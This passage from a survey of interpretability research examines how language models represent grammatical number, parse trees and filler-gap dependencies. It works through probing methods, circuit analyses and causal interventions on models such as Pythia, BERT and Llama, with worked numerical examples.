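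The privative analysis therefore fits how these transformers represent nouns, but not at every stage. Close to the output, Yao and colleagues found some neurons that respond to plural subjects and others that respond to singular ones, and Solinsky and Pakhomov found separate features for singular and plural verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the asymmetry between singular and plural comes from the models' training language rather than from the models. If so, other networks trained on English should have it too, but the LSTM had both a singular unit and a plural one, which counts somewhat against their suggestion.

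A privative plural, where the model marks plural but leaves singular unmarked, also helps to explain some errors. When the main subject is plural, as in "the boys that the mother", Pythia-70m copies a plural feature onto every later word in the clause. That feature interferes with the verb that should agree with "mother". Removing it from the last word made the model favour singular verbs more strongly and removed much of the plural subject's interference. A singular main subject adds no comparable feature, and it does interfere less with Pythia's verb agreement.

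In the same experiments, forcing one feature to a high value reliably made the model produce plural verbs after a relative clause, which suggested that the feature was part of the agreement mechanism. In normal operation, however, the feature's value depended on the noun inside the clause, and the model did not use it to choose the main verb. An intervention can therefore change a behaviour through a feature that the model does not normally use for that behaviour.

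The other warning concerns how the model identifies the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for a "subject" feature in the vectors that determine which earlier words an attention head reads from. For 11.0% of the features, removing the feature cut the link between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half, but the same was true of 11.6% of random directions. They could trace grammatical number through the model, but could not trace how the model selects the noun that the verb agrees with.

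### How the circuit changes during training

Yao and colleagues mainly studied how agreement develops. They examined saved copies of Pythia-1b from different points in its training, along with ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got both members of a minimal pair right 99.0% of the time. By the end of training, it did so 94.8% of the time.

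The mechanism still kept changing. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for at least half of the model's agreement behaviour. By step 18,000 it took 21, and at the end 31. The number also fell in all ten runs of the smaller model, though only from 446 to 255 in one run that had a setback late in training. The attention heads involved changed too. Two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1b accounted for most of the behaviour at first, but from step 18,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important. None of the smaller models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. Anyone who had located the category early in training would have had to look for it again, and could hardly have known this from the model's behaviour.

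In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They tested it with the agreement gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. The average gap was 3.48, which makes the right form about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. When they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the gap became −2.29, making the other form about 10 times as likely. Changing the subject itself would have brought the gap to −3.48, so the circuit achieved (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the full effect. One of the attention head's 256 dimensions carried essentially all of its contribution.

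Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences like "the guard near the doctors", but it worked about as well for new subjects, new verbs, relative clauses and 80 sentences from Wikipedia. It did much worse when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "the guard near the doctors often", achieving only 42% of the full effect. They suspect the circuit's last few neurons are specific to verbs that directly follow a noun phrase. They chose some of its parts by hand and do not present it as the complete mechanism.

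All of these sentences were in English. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two models with eight billion parameters each, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and found that many languages often share the same features for number, gender and tense. Removing only the shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to change specific grammatical properties of the models' translations. Even in the much smaller Pythia-70m, the feature that promotes plural English verbs also promotes French "sont" and Portuguese "são" (both meaning "are") and Italian "hanno" ("have").

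### Number on the five tests

Probes can read grammatical number from a model's internal states, and attractors are an unusually good test of whether a probe is selective. A probe that has learned only the number of the nearest noun will fail on "the key to the cabinets". The probe trained on the LSTM's other units failed in this way, while the two long-range units pass. The encoding of number also generalizes across constructions, vocabulary and languages, with known exceptions such as the adverb and the doubly nested clause. The evidence that models use this information is stronger than it is for word class, because changing the stored number changes the verb form as predicted and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

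It is less clear whether number is unified. In Pythia-70m, one plural feature responds mostly to nouns for people and organisations, and another mostly to nouns for physical objects. But Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that belong together, and in each of the two larger models a single plural feature dominated in all three constructions they tested. Yao and colleagues tested unity more directly by copying the circuit's activations from one construction into another. Copying between constructions that separate the subject from the verb achieved 72% to 97% of the full effect. Copying into those constructions from sentences with nothing between subject and verb achieved only 53% to 59%. This fits the earlier signs that models partly handle adjacent and separated words in different ways. Number passes the fifth test when the subject and verb are separated,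 but only partly passes it for agreement as a whole.

Grammatical number does better than any other syntactic category in this comparison, largely because of the task. The subject's number often decides which of two forms comes next, so a model learning to predict words is penalized when it gets the number wrong. In a sentence like "the key to the cabinets is", the model also has to carry the number from one position to another, and researchers can trace and interrupt that path. They can change "key" to "keys", leave every other word alone, and know from grammar that the output should change from "is" to "are". People also rarely disagree about which nouns are plural, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain a failed experiment.

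## Parse trees

Subject–verb agreement relates two words, while a parse tree describes how all the words in a sentence fit together. In a dependency tree, which is one kind of parse tree, every word except the root depends on another word, called its head. In "dogs that bark bite", the root is the main verb, "bite". "Dogs" depends on "bite" as its subject. "Bark" depends on "dogs" because the relative clause "that bark" describes the dogs, and "that" depends on "bark" as its subject. Annotation schemes draw some links differently, but all of them produce a tree.

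The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Dogs" and "bite" are one link apart, although two words stand between them in the sentence. "Bark" and "bite" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart, because the path runs through "dogs". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, since joining every pair at distance 1 rebuilds it.

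A parse tree is a pattern of relations among all the words in a sentence, so a single direction can't represent it the way one can represent "plural". Researchers looking for trees in a network first had to decide what pattern of activations would count as one.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that the distance between two activations might encode the distance between the words in the tree. Activations also carry much besides syntax, so the probe first applies a matrix B, which can keep some directions and discard others. The same B has to work for every sentence:

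‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

To compute the left side, one subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares each entry and adds up the squares. Hewitt and Manning trained B on newspaper sentences that already had parse trees, by minimising the average error over all pairs of words:

sum over sentences of (1/n²) · Σ |tree distance − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

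Here n is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence has n² pairs, so dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

They used squared distances because these worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. Suppose each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance after three steps is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the number of links. Ordinary distances can't fit a word with three dependents, because every two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the head, and three points can't all do that.

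For example, if the activations have three entries and B has the rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), then B maps (a, b, c) to (a − c, b).

| Word | Activation h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (4, 0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| that | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| bark | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| bite | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
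| dogs, bite | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| dogs, bark | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| that, bark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, that | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| bark, bite | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| that, bite | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A minimum spanning tree turns these distances into a parse. The procedure joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on until all the words are connected, skipping any link that would close a loop. Before B is applied, it joins "that" to "bark", then "bark" to "bite", then "dogs" to "bark", which wrongly attaches "bite" to the word next to it. After B is applied, the three pairs at distance 1 are the three true links, so the tree is right even though one distance is still 5 instead of 3.

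### Why the result persuaded people

The usual score is the share of true links that appear in the recovered tree, ignoring their direction. In the example it is two out of three before B and three out of three after. Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that should not be able to parse:

| What the tree came from | Links recovered (%) | Correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
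| Joining each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| An untrained network on top of those vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Nearly half the links in these sentences join neighbouring words, so a score of 50% is easy to reach. BERT-large beat the untrained network by almost 23 points. A second probe used the squared length of Bh to estimate how many links separate a word from the root. These estimates also show which of two linked words is the head. On layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the best baseline.

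Neither model was given parse trees in training, and the probe seemed too simple to build them by itself. On word vectors that ignore context, it did worse than a baseline that simply joined each word to the next. The hypothesis was also strict, because one matrix had to fit the distances between all pairs of words in all sentences, and reducing BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128 worked as well as keeping more.

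The result also suggested how a model might make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the key to the cabinets is", the verb is closer in the tree to "key" than to "cabinets", so a model could identify the subject as the noun nearest the verb in this transformed space. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, illustrated the idea with four sentences containing progressively more attractors. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all four, although it made other mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. The post presents this explanation only as a suggestion and notes that BERT's input included the correct verb form.

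The geometry also appears in languages other than English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes extending this work to a multilingual version of BERT, where a single linear probe reconstructed tree distances in all the languages tested.

### Using angles for the type of relation

Distances can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because in both sentences each noun is one link from the verb. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the angle of a link encodes its type. Their polar probe also learns a single matrix B, but with an additional objective. Each link is represented by the difference between the activations of its two words, and for two links s and s′, the cosine of the angle between Bs and Bs′ should be 1 if the links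 have the same type and 0 if they have different types.

The example above happens to work this way. The step from "bite" to its subject "dogs" is (1, 0), and so is the step from "bark" to its subject "that". The step from "dogs" to its relative clause is (0, 1). To classify a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction for each type and chooses the closest match. It identifies the head by whether the link points along that average or against it.

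The example also shows that the two objectives can conflict. The path from "bite" to "that" has three links. Two are subject links, which point the same way, so their lengths add before squaring, and the squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5 instead of 3. If links of the same type always share a direction, squared distance can't always equal the number of links. For some sentences, then, a perfect polar code and a perfect distance code are incompatible, and the probe can only approximate at least one of them.

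The polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe and was much better at distinguishing types of link, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.74. On a model with random weights, it did no better than chance. Raw activations scored 0.80 without any probe, probably because words of the same class lie close together, so part of the polar probe's result may reflect word class. When links counted only if their ends, direction and type were all correct, the probe recovered 70.2% of them in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

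### Sentences made of invented words

Ordinary sentences contain many clues to their structure besides grammar. Anyone who knows what "dog", "chase" and "cat" mean can guess how the words are related without parsing the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove such clues in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They trained probes on normal sentences, then tested them on sentences in which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were replaced with invented words whenever one with the right grammatical form was available. For example, "the dogs chase a cat" might become "the plonks drelve a snib". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that had isolated syntax should do equally well.

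They tested the structural probe and the related perceptron probe, which learns distances that yield the correct spanning tree instead of trying to match every tree distance. The perceptron probe recovered an average of 15.4 percentage points fewer links across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still beat a baseline of fixed word vectors and position information by 20.4 points.

The structural probe fared worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that guesses the most typical tree from sentence length alone. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from joining each word to the next.

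The probes evidently used meaning as well as grammar, but the drop probably overstates how much. The invented sentences kept the original trees, even where only meaning had determined the tree. In "ate pasta with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" belongs with "ate", while in "ate pasta with a sauce", "with a sauce" belongs with "pasta". If "pasta", "fork" and "sauce" were replaced with invented words, nobody could tell which tree was right. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also note that the probes may be at fault, since they had never trained on such sentences. The paper draws no conclusion about what the models know.

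They add that undirected, unlabeled trees are a limited representation of syntax. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and labels for the 36 relation types in their annotation scheme raises the number to over a billion.

### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (August 2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues examined which links the structural and polar probes miss. They trained both on activations from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large on ordinary web text, then tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 generated ones that varied one property at a time.

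The number of words between subject and verb mattered most. Inserting adverbs, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", varied this number without adding another noun. With just two words between subject and verb, the share of subject–verb links that the probes recovered had already fallen by about 40 percentage points. The training data may contribute to this drop, since most of its links join neighbouring words.

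The probes also did worse as depth, the number of links between a word and the root, increased. In ordinary sentences, they did no better than raw activations when the head was ten links deep. But the distance between two words usually mattered more than their depth. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the most deeply embedded pair is "fox" and "protects", which are adjacent. The probes recovered such inner pairs more often than the outer ones.

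A single extra noun near the verb could make the probes parse a sentence wrongly. In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. This was less of a problem with BERT, which can use the words on both sides of each word. Llama and Mistral compute the activation for "keys" without access to later words, so it cannot reflect the verb.

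Attractors mislead people and language models more when they differ in number from the subject, but the polar probe did worse when the attractor and subject had the same number, presumably because the verb form then did not show which noun was the subject. The probe also made more errors when the verb form was ungrammatical. Both results suggest that it partly relies on agreement to find the link between subject and verb, although researchers originally hoped that this link would explain agreement.

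Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how predictable each word was by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word in its context. Surprisal had little or no effect on the probes' accuracy in ordinary sentences, and small, inconsistent effects in the generated ones. The researchers expect the probes to be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deep links. The results for invented words seem to count against that, but an unexpected real word still has a meaning and a familiar grammatical class, which an invented word lacks.

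Overall, both probes still recovered links far more accurately than raw activations or a baseline that mostly joined neighbours. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly with distance.

An average score can hide large differences between grammatical relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored 42 relations separately in five models. The probe did best on fixed phrases and on the auxiliary verbs of passive sentences. It did worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", even though some of these are common in the training data.

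Distance explained much of the variation, and so did the variety of words that can be the head. Counting different head words would treat "big" and "large" as no more alike than "big" and "Tuesday", so Vigneaux and colleagues used a measure that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ [Σ p(y) · Z(x, y)]

Here p(x) is the share of a relation's heads that are the word x, the inner sum runs over all heads y, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with similarity 0, each inner sum is 0.5 and H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.9, each inner sum is 0.95 and H is 0.07 bits.

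In BERT-base, each additional bit of H was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in the share of links recovered. Together with the average and spread of the distances, H accounted for about 74% of the variation between relations, and the pattern held in the other four models. In a grammar, "subject of" is the same relation whether the verb is "bite" or "resemble". Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of variety as a sign that models represent relations less abstractly than a grammar does. But a single linear map may have more trouble fitting a varied set of words, and the regression can't separate the two explanations.

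### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If probes measure what a model has learned about syntax, models from which probes recover more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to eight billion parameters. It measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs covering 13 areas of English grammar. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and a model is correct if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability.

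They trained three syntactic probes on each model: the structural probe, the orthogonal probe and the head-word probe. Like the structural probe, the orthogonal probe predicts tree distance, but its map can only rotate the activations and then stretch or shrink each dimension. The head-word probe identifies each word's head, so it also has to get the direction of the link right.

A model with better activations in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, whether or not it uses trees. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe with a task unrelated to sentence structure. For pairs of words in the same class, it predicts how far apart the words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They then fitted a line across the 32 models:

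BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

A β₁ of 0.13 would mean that a model whose probe score is ten points higher tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. In the table, p is the probability of a slope at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two scores were unrelated, and adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe accounts for.

| Probe | β₁ | p | Adjusted R² |
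|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The only significant result came from a control probe, and its effect was tiny.

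The syntactic probes did little better in individual areas of grammar. The structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy in matching words such as "himself" and "themselves" to the nouns they refer to, but not accuracy in any other area, including subject–verb agreement. One of the control probes significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, although its training had nothing to do with them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into a single correlation.

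An average over all links might hide the few that matter for a particular pair, so they also examined those links directly. In "the prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the choice between "aggravate" and "aggravates" depends on the link between "prints" and the verb. They took four difficult sets of pairs, two on agreement and two on the link between a question word and its verb, and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in the sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the probe's success or failure matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

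Unrelated outcomes could easily produce such figures. If a model chose correctly 90% of the time and the probe independently found the link half the time, both would be right or both wrong in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. The match rate also depends on how hard each task is, so it is a crude measure of their connection. But a comparison within each model also suggested a weak connection. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the sentences they judged correctly.

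These results don't show that models ignore the tree. With 32 models, a modest relation could go undetected, and Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any activations. They cite work by Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy, who altered activations to remove what a probe had found. This sometimes changed a model's behaviour as predicted, but not consistently across models or probes.

The other possibility is that the probes measure the wrong thing, which seems more likely for agreement. The polar probe often fails on "the keys to the cabinet are", but models much smaller than Llama-2 usually choose the right verb after such a subject, so they must connect "keys" with "are" somehow. An attention head could do this without the two words' activations being close together under any fixed map. A probe that measures closeness could therefore miss a link the model relies on. It could also find a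 tree-like pattern that the model doesn't need.

### Parse trees on the five tests

Parse trees are at least approximately readable. A linear map recovers most links between words, but it misses about one in six even in BERT-large on newspaper text. The evidence for very large models is less direct. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* reports that DeepSeek-V3 encodes sentence structure at least partly linearly, but it compared whole sentences and did not reconstruct links.

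The probes are only partly selective. They clearly outperform probes of untrained networks and baselines that link neighbouring words, but they also use word meaning and are biased towards linking nearby words. They also generalise only partly. A single map works across languages, but accuracy falls sharply on invented words and on long or deep links.

It is not yet known whether models use the tree. Interventions have had inconsistent effects, and probe scores do not predict grammatical behaviour. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that models use the structure these probes detect. The polar probe provides evidence for a single abstract code, because links of the same type point in similar directions at different levels of a sentence. However, the large differences between relations and the effect of varied heads are evidence against such a code.

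The evidence for parse trees in models is much weaker than the evidence for grammatical number, partly because a model never has to produce a tree. Predicting a word usually requires only a few of the links between words in a sentence, and a model could handle each kind of link separately without assembling the whole tree.

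## Filler–gap dependencies and rival grammars

Every parse-tree probe is trained on trees drawn by people, and linguists disagree about how to draw them. In "dogs sleep in the garden", they agree that "in the garden" belongs with "sleep", but not on which word connects the phrase to the verb. In Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme designed to work for many languages, it is the content word, "garden". In a rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), it is the function word, "in".

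| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | sleep | sleep |
| sleep | none (root) | none (root) |
| in | garden | sleep |
| the | garden | garden |
| garden | sleep | in |

"Sleep" and "garden" are therefore one link apart in UD and two in SUD. UD's choice makes languages easier to compare. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) gives the example of Finnish, which expresses "from the room" in one word, "huoneesta". Because UD links the verb directly to the noun, Finnish and English get the same structure. SUD shows such differences. Some linguists even treat "the" as the head of "the company", as *Neural Bi-Lexicalized PCFG Induction* (2021) notes. Others object that UD makes links needlessly long. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) reports that Osborne and Gerdes found shorter links in more purely syntactic trees in nearly all languages.

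### Which trees fit the activations

If a model's activations encode one of these trees, a probe might recover it more accurately than the other. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues tested this in 13 languages, using a multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language. They trained the structural probe, including its depth version, on both kinds of tree.

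UD fitted better on average. With BERT's layer 7, the probe was about three percentage points more accurate at finding each word's head under UD than under SUD, and four points more accurate when it could use all layers. UD's lead exceeded ten points for Italian and Japanese. The results for Basque leaned towards SUD, and those for Finnish, Korean and Turkish didn't clearly favour either.

Much of this variation follows the height of the trees. SUD trees are usually taller, because function words add steps between content words. The average longest path from the root grows from 4.4 links under UD to 8.2 under SUD in Japanese, but only from 3.9 to 4.1 in Korean. UD's lead tended to be larger in languages where the height increased more (a correlation of 0.82). Structural probes do worse on words deep in a tree, so UD's advantage may come from the probe and not from BERT.

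To check whether SUD trees are simply harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes. The parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly under UD and 89.6% under SUD, not a significant difference. But training also adjusted BERT, and the parsers may handle tall trees in ways that a linear map cannot, so the check doesn't rule out a bias in the probe.

A different method reversed the result. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) induced English trees without training on labelled ones, and these trees matched 59.0% of SUD's links but only 46.4% of UD's. *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) found that UD's standard choices do not consistently improve accuracy even for ordinary parsers, and that scores vary considerably by language. Kulmizev and Nivre called the 2020 experiment a "cautionary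 tale" about probing for trees.

Many linguistic theories use neither scheme but constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. The noun phrase "the garden", for example, is inside the prepositional phrase "in the garden", which is inside the verb phrase "sleep in the garden". *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt such trees from the activations of four transformers. For each pair of neighbouring words, a linear probe predicted the type of the smallest phrase that contains both. In "dogs sleep in the garden", the correct types are, in order, sentence, verb phrase, prepositional phrase and noun phrase. A second probe predicted how the depth of that phrase changes from one pair to the next, and a third predicted which words form a phrase by themselves.

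The trees from RoBERTa scored 82.6 on F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. A BERT with random weights scored 51.4. Arps and colleagues then replaced two thirds of the words in the training and test sentences with real words from similar grammatical positions. This turned the sentences into nonsense, but RoBERTa's trees still scored 72.8. On the related task of naming the smallest phrase that contains two given words, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, with a selectivity of 58.3 points.

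Linear probes can therefore recover UD, SUD and constituency trees from similar models, which is less surprising given how much the trees have in common. Arps and colleagues found that 97% of the word groups in dependency trees also occur in constituency trees, although only 54% of those in constituency trees occur in dependency trees. A probe could fairly easily recover all three kinds of tree from a model that represented just one of them, or from a model that represented none of them exactly but kept track of which words belong together.

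A better fit thus shows which labels are easier for a particular probe to predict. To show that the model itself uses one scheme, researchers would need a case where the schemes predict different behaviour, and it is hard to think of one. The same words can come next whether "sleep" connects to "garden" directly or through "in". Neither Kulmizev et al. nor Arps et al. intervened on the activations, and Arps et al. do not claim that models use the phrases they found.

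### One mechanism for several constructions

Filler–gap dependencies affect which word comes next. In "I know what she bought", "what" is the object of "bought", so no object follows the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "bought" the gap. With "that" instead of "what", the verb needs an object after it, as in "I know that she bought it". To predict the next word, a model has to keep track of whether an earlier filler still lacks a gap.

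Gaps occur in constructions that look quite different. The counts below come from 16,622 English sentences collected from the web.

| Construction | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | the book which she bought (gap) was long | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know what she bought (gap) | 308 |
| Direct question | what did she buy (gap)? | 82 |
| Cleft | it was the book that she bought (gap) | 20 |
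| Pseudocleft | what she bought (gap) was the book | 6 |
| Topicalization | the book, she bought (gap) | 6 |

Linguistic theories largely agree that filler–gap constructions share many properties. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models also handle them with a shared mechanism. It covered seven constructions, counting embedded questions after "know" and after "wonder" separately.

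Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a direction a of length 1. It then takes an activation b from a sentence without a gap and an activation s from its partner with one, and changes only b's position along a:

new activation = b + (s · a − b · a) a

If b = (3, 1), s = (1, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8), then b · a = 2.6 and s · a = 3.8. The difference is 1.2, so the new activation is (3, 1) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 1.96), which is as far along a as s is. Training chooses the direction a that best makes the model continue one sentence as it would continue the other.

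They measured the effect as the change in the log odds between the two continuations. Suppose "it" is ten times as likely as a full stop after "I know that she bought". If the swap makes the full stop ten times as likely as "it", the effect is log(10 × 10) = 4.6.

To test for sharing, they learned a direction from all but one of the constructions and applied it to the one left out. The table gives the average effects in Pythia-1.4b, calculated from their regression, for sentences like "I know who the man liked". The last column uses the training constructions with things in place of people, so "who" becomes "what".

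| Where they made the swap | Training constructions | Left-out construction | Training constructions, other kind of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| The noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| The verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 |

About half of the effect carried over to a new construction at the filler, compared with 94% at the verb, where the model is about to predict the gap. Pythia may represent a question word and a clefted noun in partly different ways at first and more similarly later in the sentence.

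A direction that only encoded "end the sentence here" could also transfer well. Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested the directions on subject–verb agreement and on pairs such as "the man ran" and "the man liked", which call for the same two continuations but contain no filler. The effects on both controls were significantly smaller at every position.

The effect of "who" versus "what" is harder to reconcile with the theory. Whether the filler is a person or a thing should not affect the structure, but at three of the four positions it mattered more than changing the construction. This may be partly because the word expected in place of a gap was usually "him" for people and "it" for things.

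### Where sharing broke down in English

Transfer also varied between constructions. When Boguraev and colleagues learned directions from one construction at a time, rare constructions tended to receive more transfer than common ones, and common ones had a weak tendency to pass on more. Pseudoclefts received a great deal, and the researchers propose that this is because pseudoclefts appear too rarely in training for a model to develop a separate mechanism, so it reuses one from similar, more common constructions.

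Two of the seven constructions don't fit this pattern. Topicalization is as rare as the pseudocleft but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common but transferred little to the others. Boguraev and colleagues point out that both are grammatically unlike the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the overall finding as a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

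The directions also transferred poorly from one clause to two. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction learned from single-clause sentences worked as far as "nurse", lost its effect around "said" and recovered by "liked". Nothing up to "nurse" shows that another clause is coming. The direction's failure around "said" is more of a problem for the theory, because linguists treat a gap in a second clause as the same kind of dependency.

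Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the model components that process filler–gap dependencies. They replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and layers with those from the partner sentence, which required no learned direction. In Pythia-1b, the same three heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a shared mechanism concentrated in a few heads.

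However, the mechanism developed faster for embedded questions than for pseudoclefts. Of 143,000 training steps, the effects for embedded questions were close to their final strength by step 4,000, while the effects for pseudoclefts were still below final strength at step 10,000.

Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on "any" and "ever", which usually need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. "No student has ever left" is fine, but "the student has ever left" is not. Some linguists have tried to explain all such contexts with a single logical property. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight of these contexts and found that the important components varied, with no shared mechanism. So the method, which did find sharing among filler–gap constructions, does not find it in every group of constructions that linguists have proposed.

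To test whether the three heads mattered beyond these templates, the researchers multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5 and ran the BLiMP grammar benchmark. Accuracy on filler–gap items rose or stayed the same, apart from one irregular case. It also rose on subject–verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and verb. The heads may therefore help with long-distance dependencies in general, not just the filler–gap dependencies the researchers were looking for.

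The results also cast doubt on learned directions. Kumon and Yanaka's directions failed to generalise to sentences with entirely new vocabulary and a different template, while swapping whole components gave consistent results. The percentages from the 2025 experiment may therefore partly reflect its narrow set of sentences, but the three heads provide independent evidence for a shared mechanism.

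### Islands

Linguists call a phrase that does not allow a gap inside it an island. In 1967 John Ross proposed that a gap cannot occur in just one of two phrases joined by "and". His rule explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But "I know what she looked down and saw" has the same form and sounds fine. People's ratings of such sentences range between these extremes.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared 25 models with human ratings of 33 such phrases. They measured how strongly a model connects the filler to a gap using surprisal S, which is higher for less expected words:

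connection = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(stop | what) − S(stop | that)]

Here "stop" means the full stop. If replacing "that" with "what" raises the surprisal of "it" from 3 to 9 and lowers that of the full stop from 8 to 2, the connection is 6 − (−6) = 12. If the surprisal of "it" rises by the same amount but that of the full stop stays at 8, the connection is 6 − 0 = 6. These scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model.

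Boguraev and Mahowald then learned directions from simple questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the joined phrases in three small models. The effect was larger when a model accepted the gap more readily. They conclude that the models use the ordinary filler–gap mechanism and block it to varying degrees. But some correlation would be expected anyway, because swapping activations between the "what" and "that" sentences has little effect if the model's predictions are much the same after both words.

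To study the blocking, they learned a direction that turns unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones. Phrases of intermediate acceptability fell in between, including ones the direction was not trained on. The effect began as early as the first verb, before the verb with the missing object. A simple classifier given only fixed word vectors for the first verb phrase sorted all 16 of the clearest cases correctly. The direction may therefore track ordinary properties of those words, such as whether the verb takes an object.

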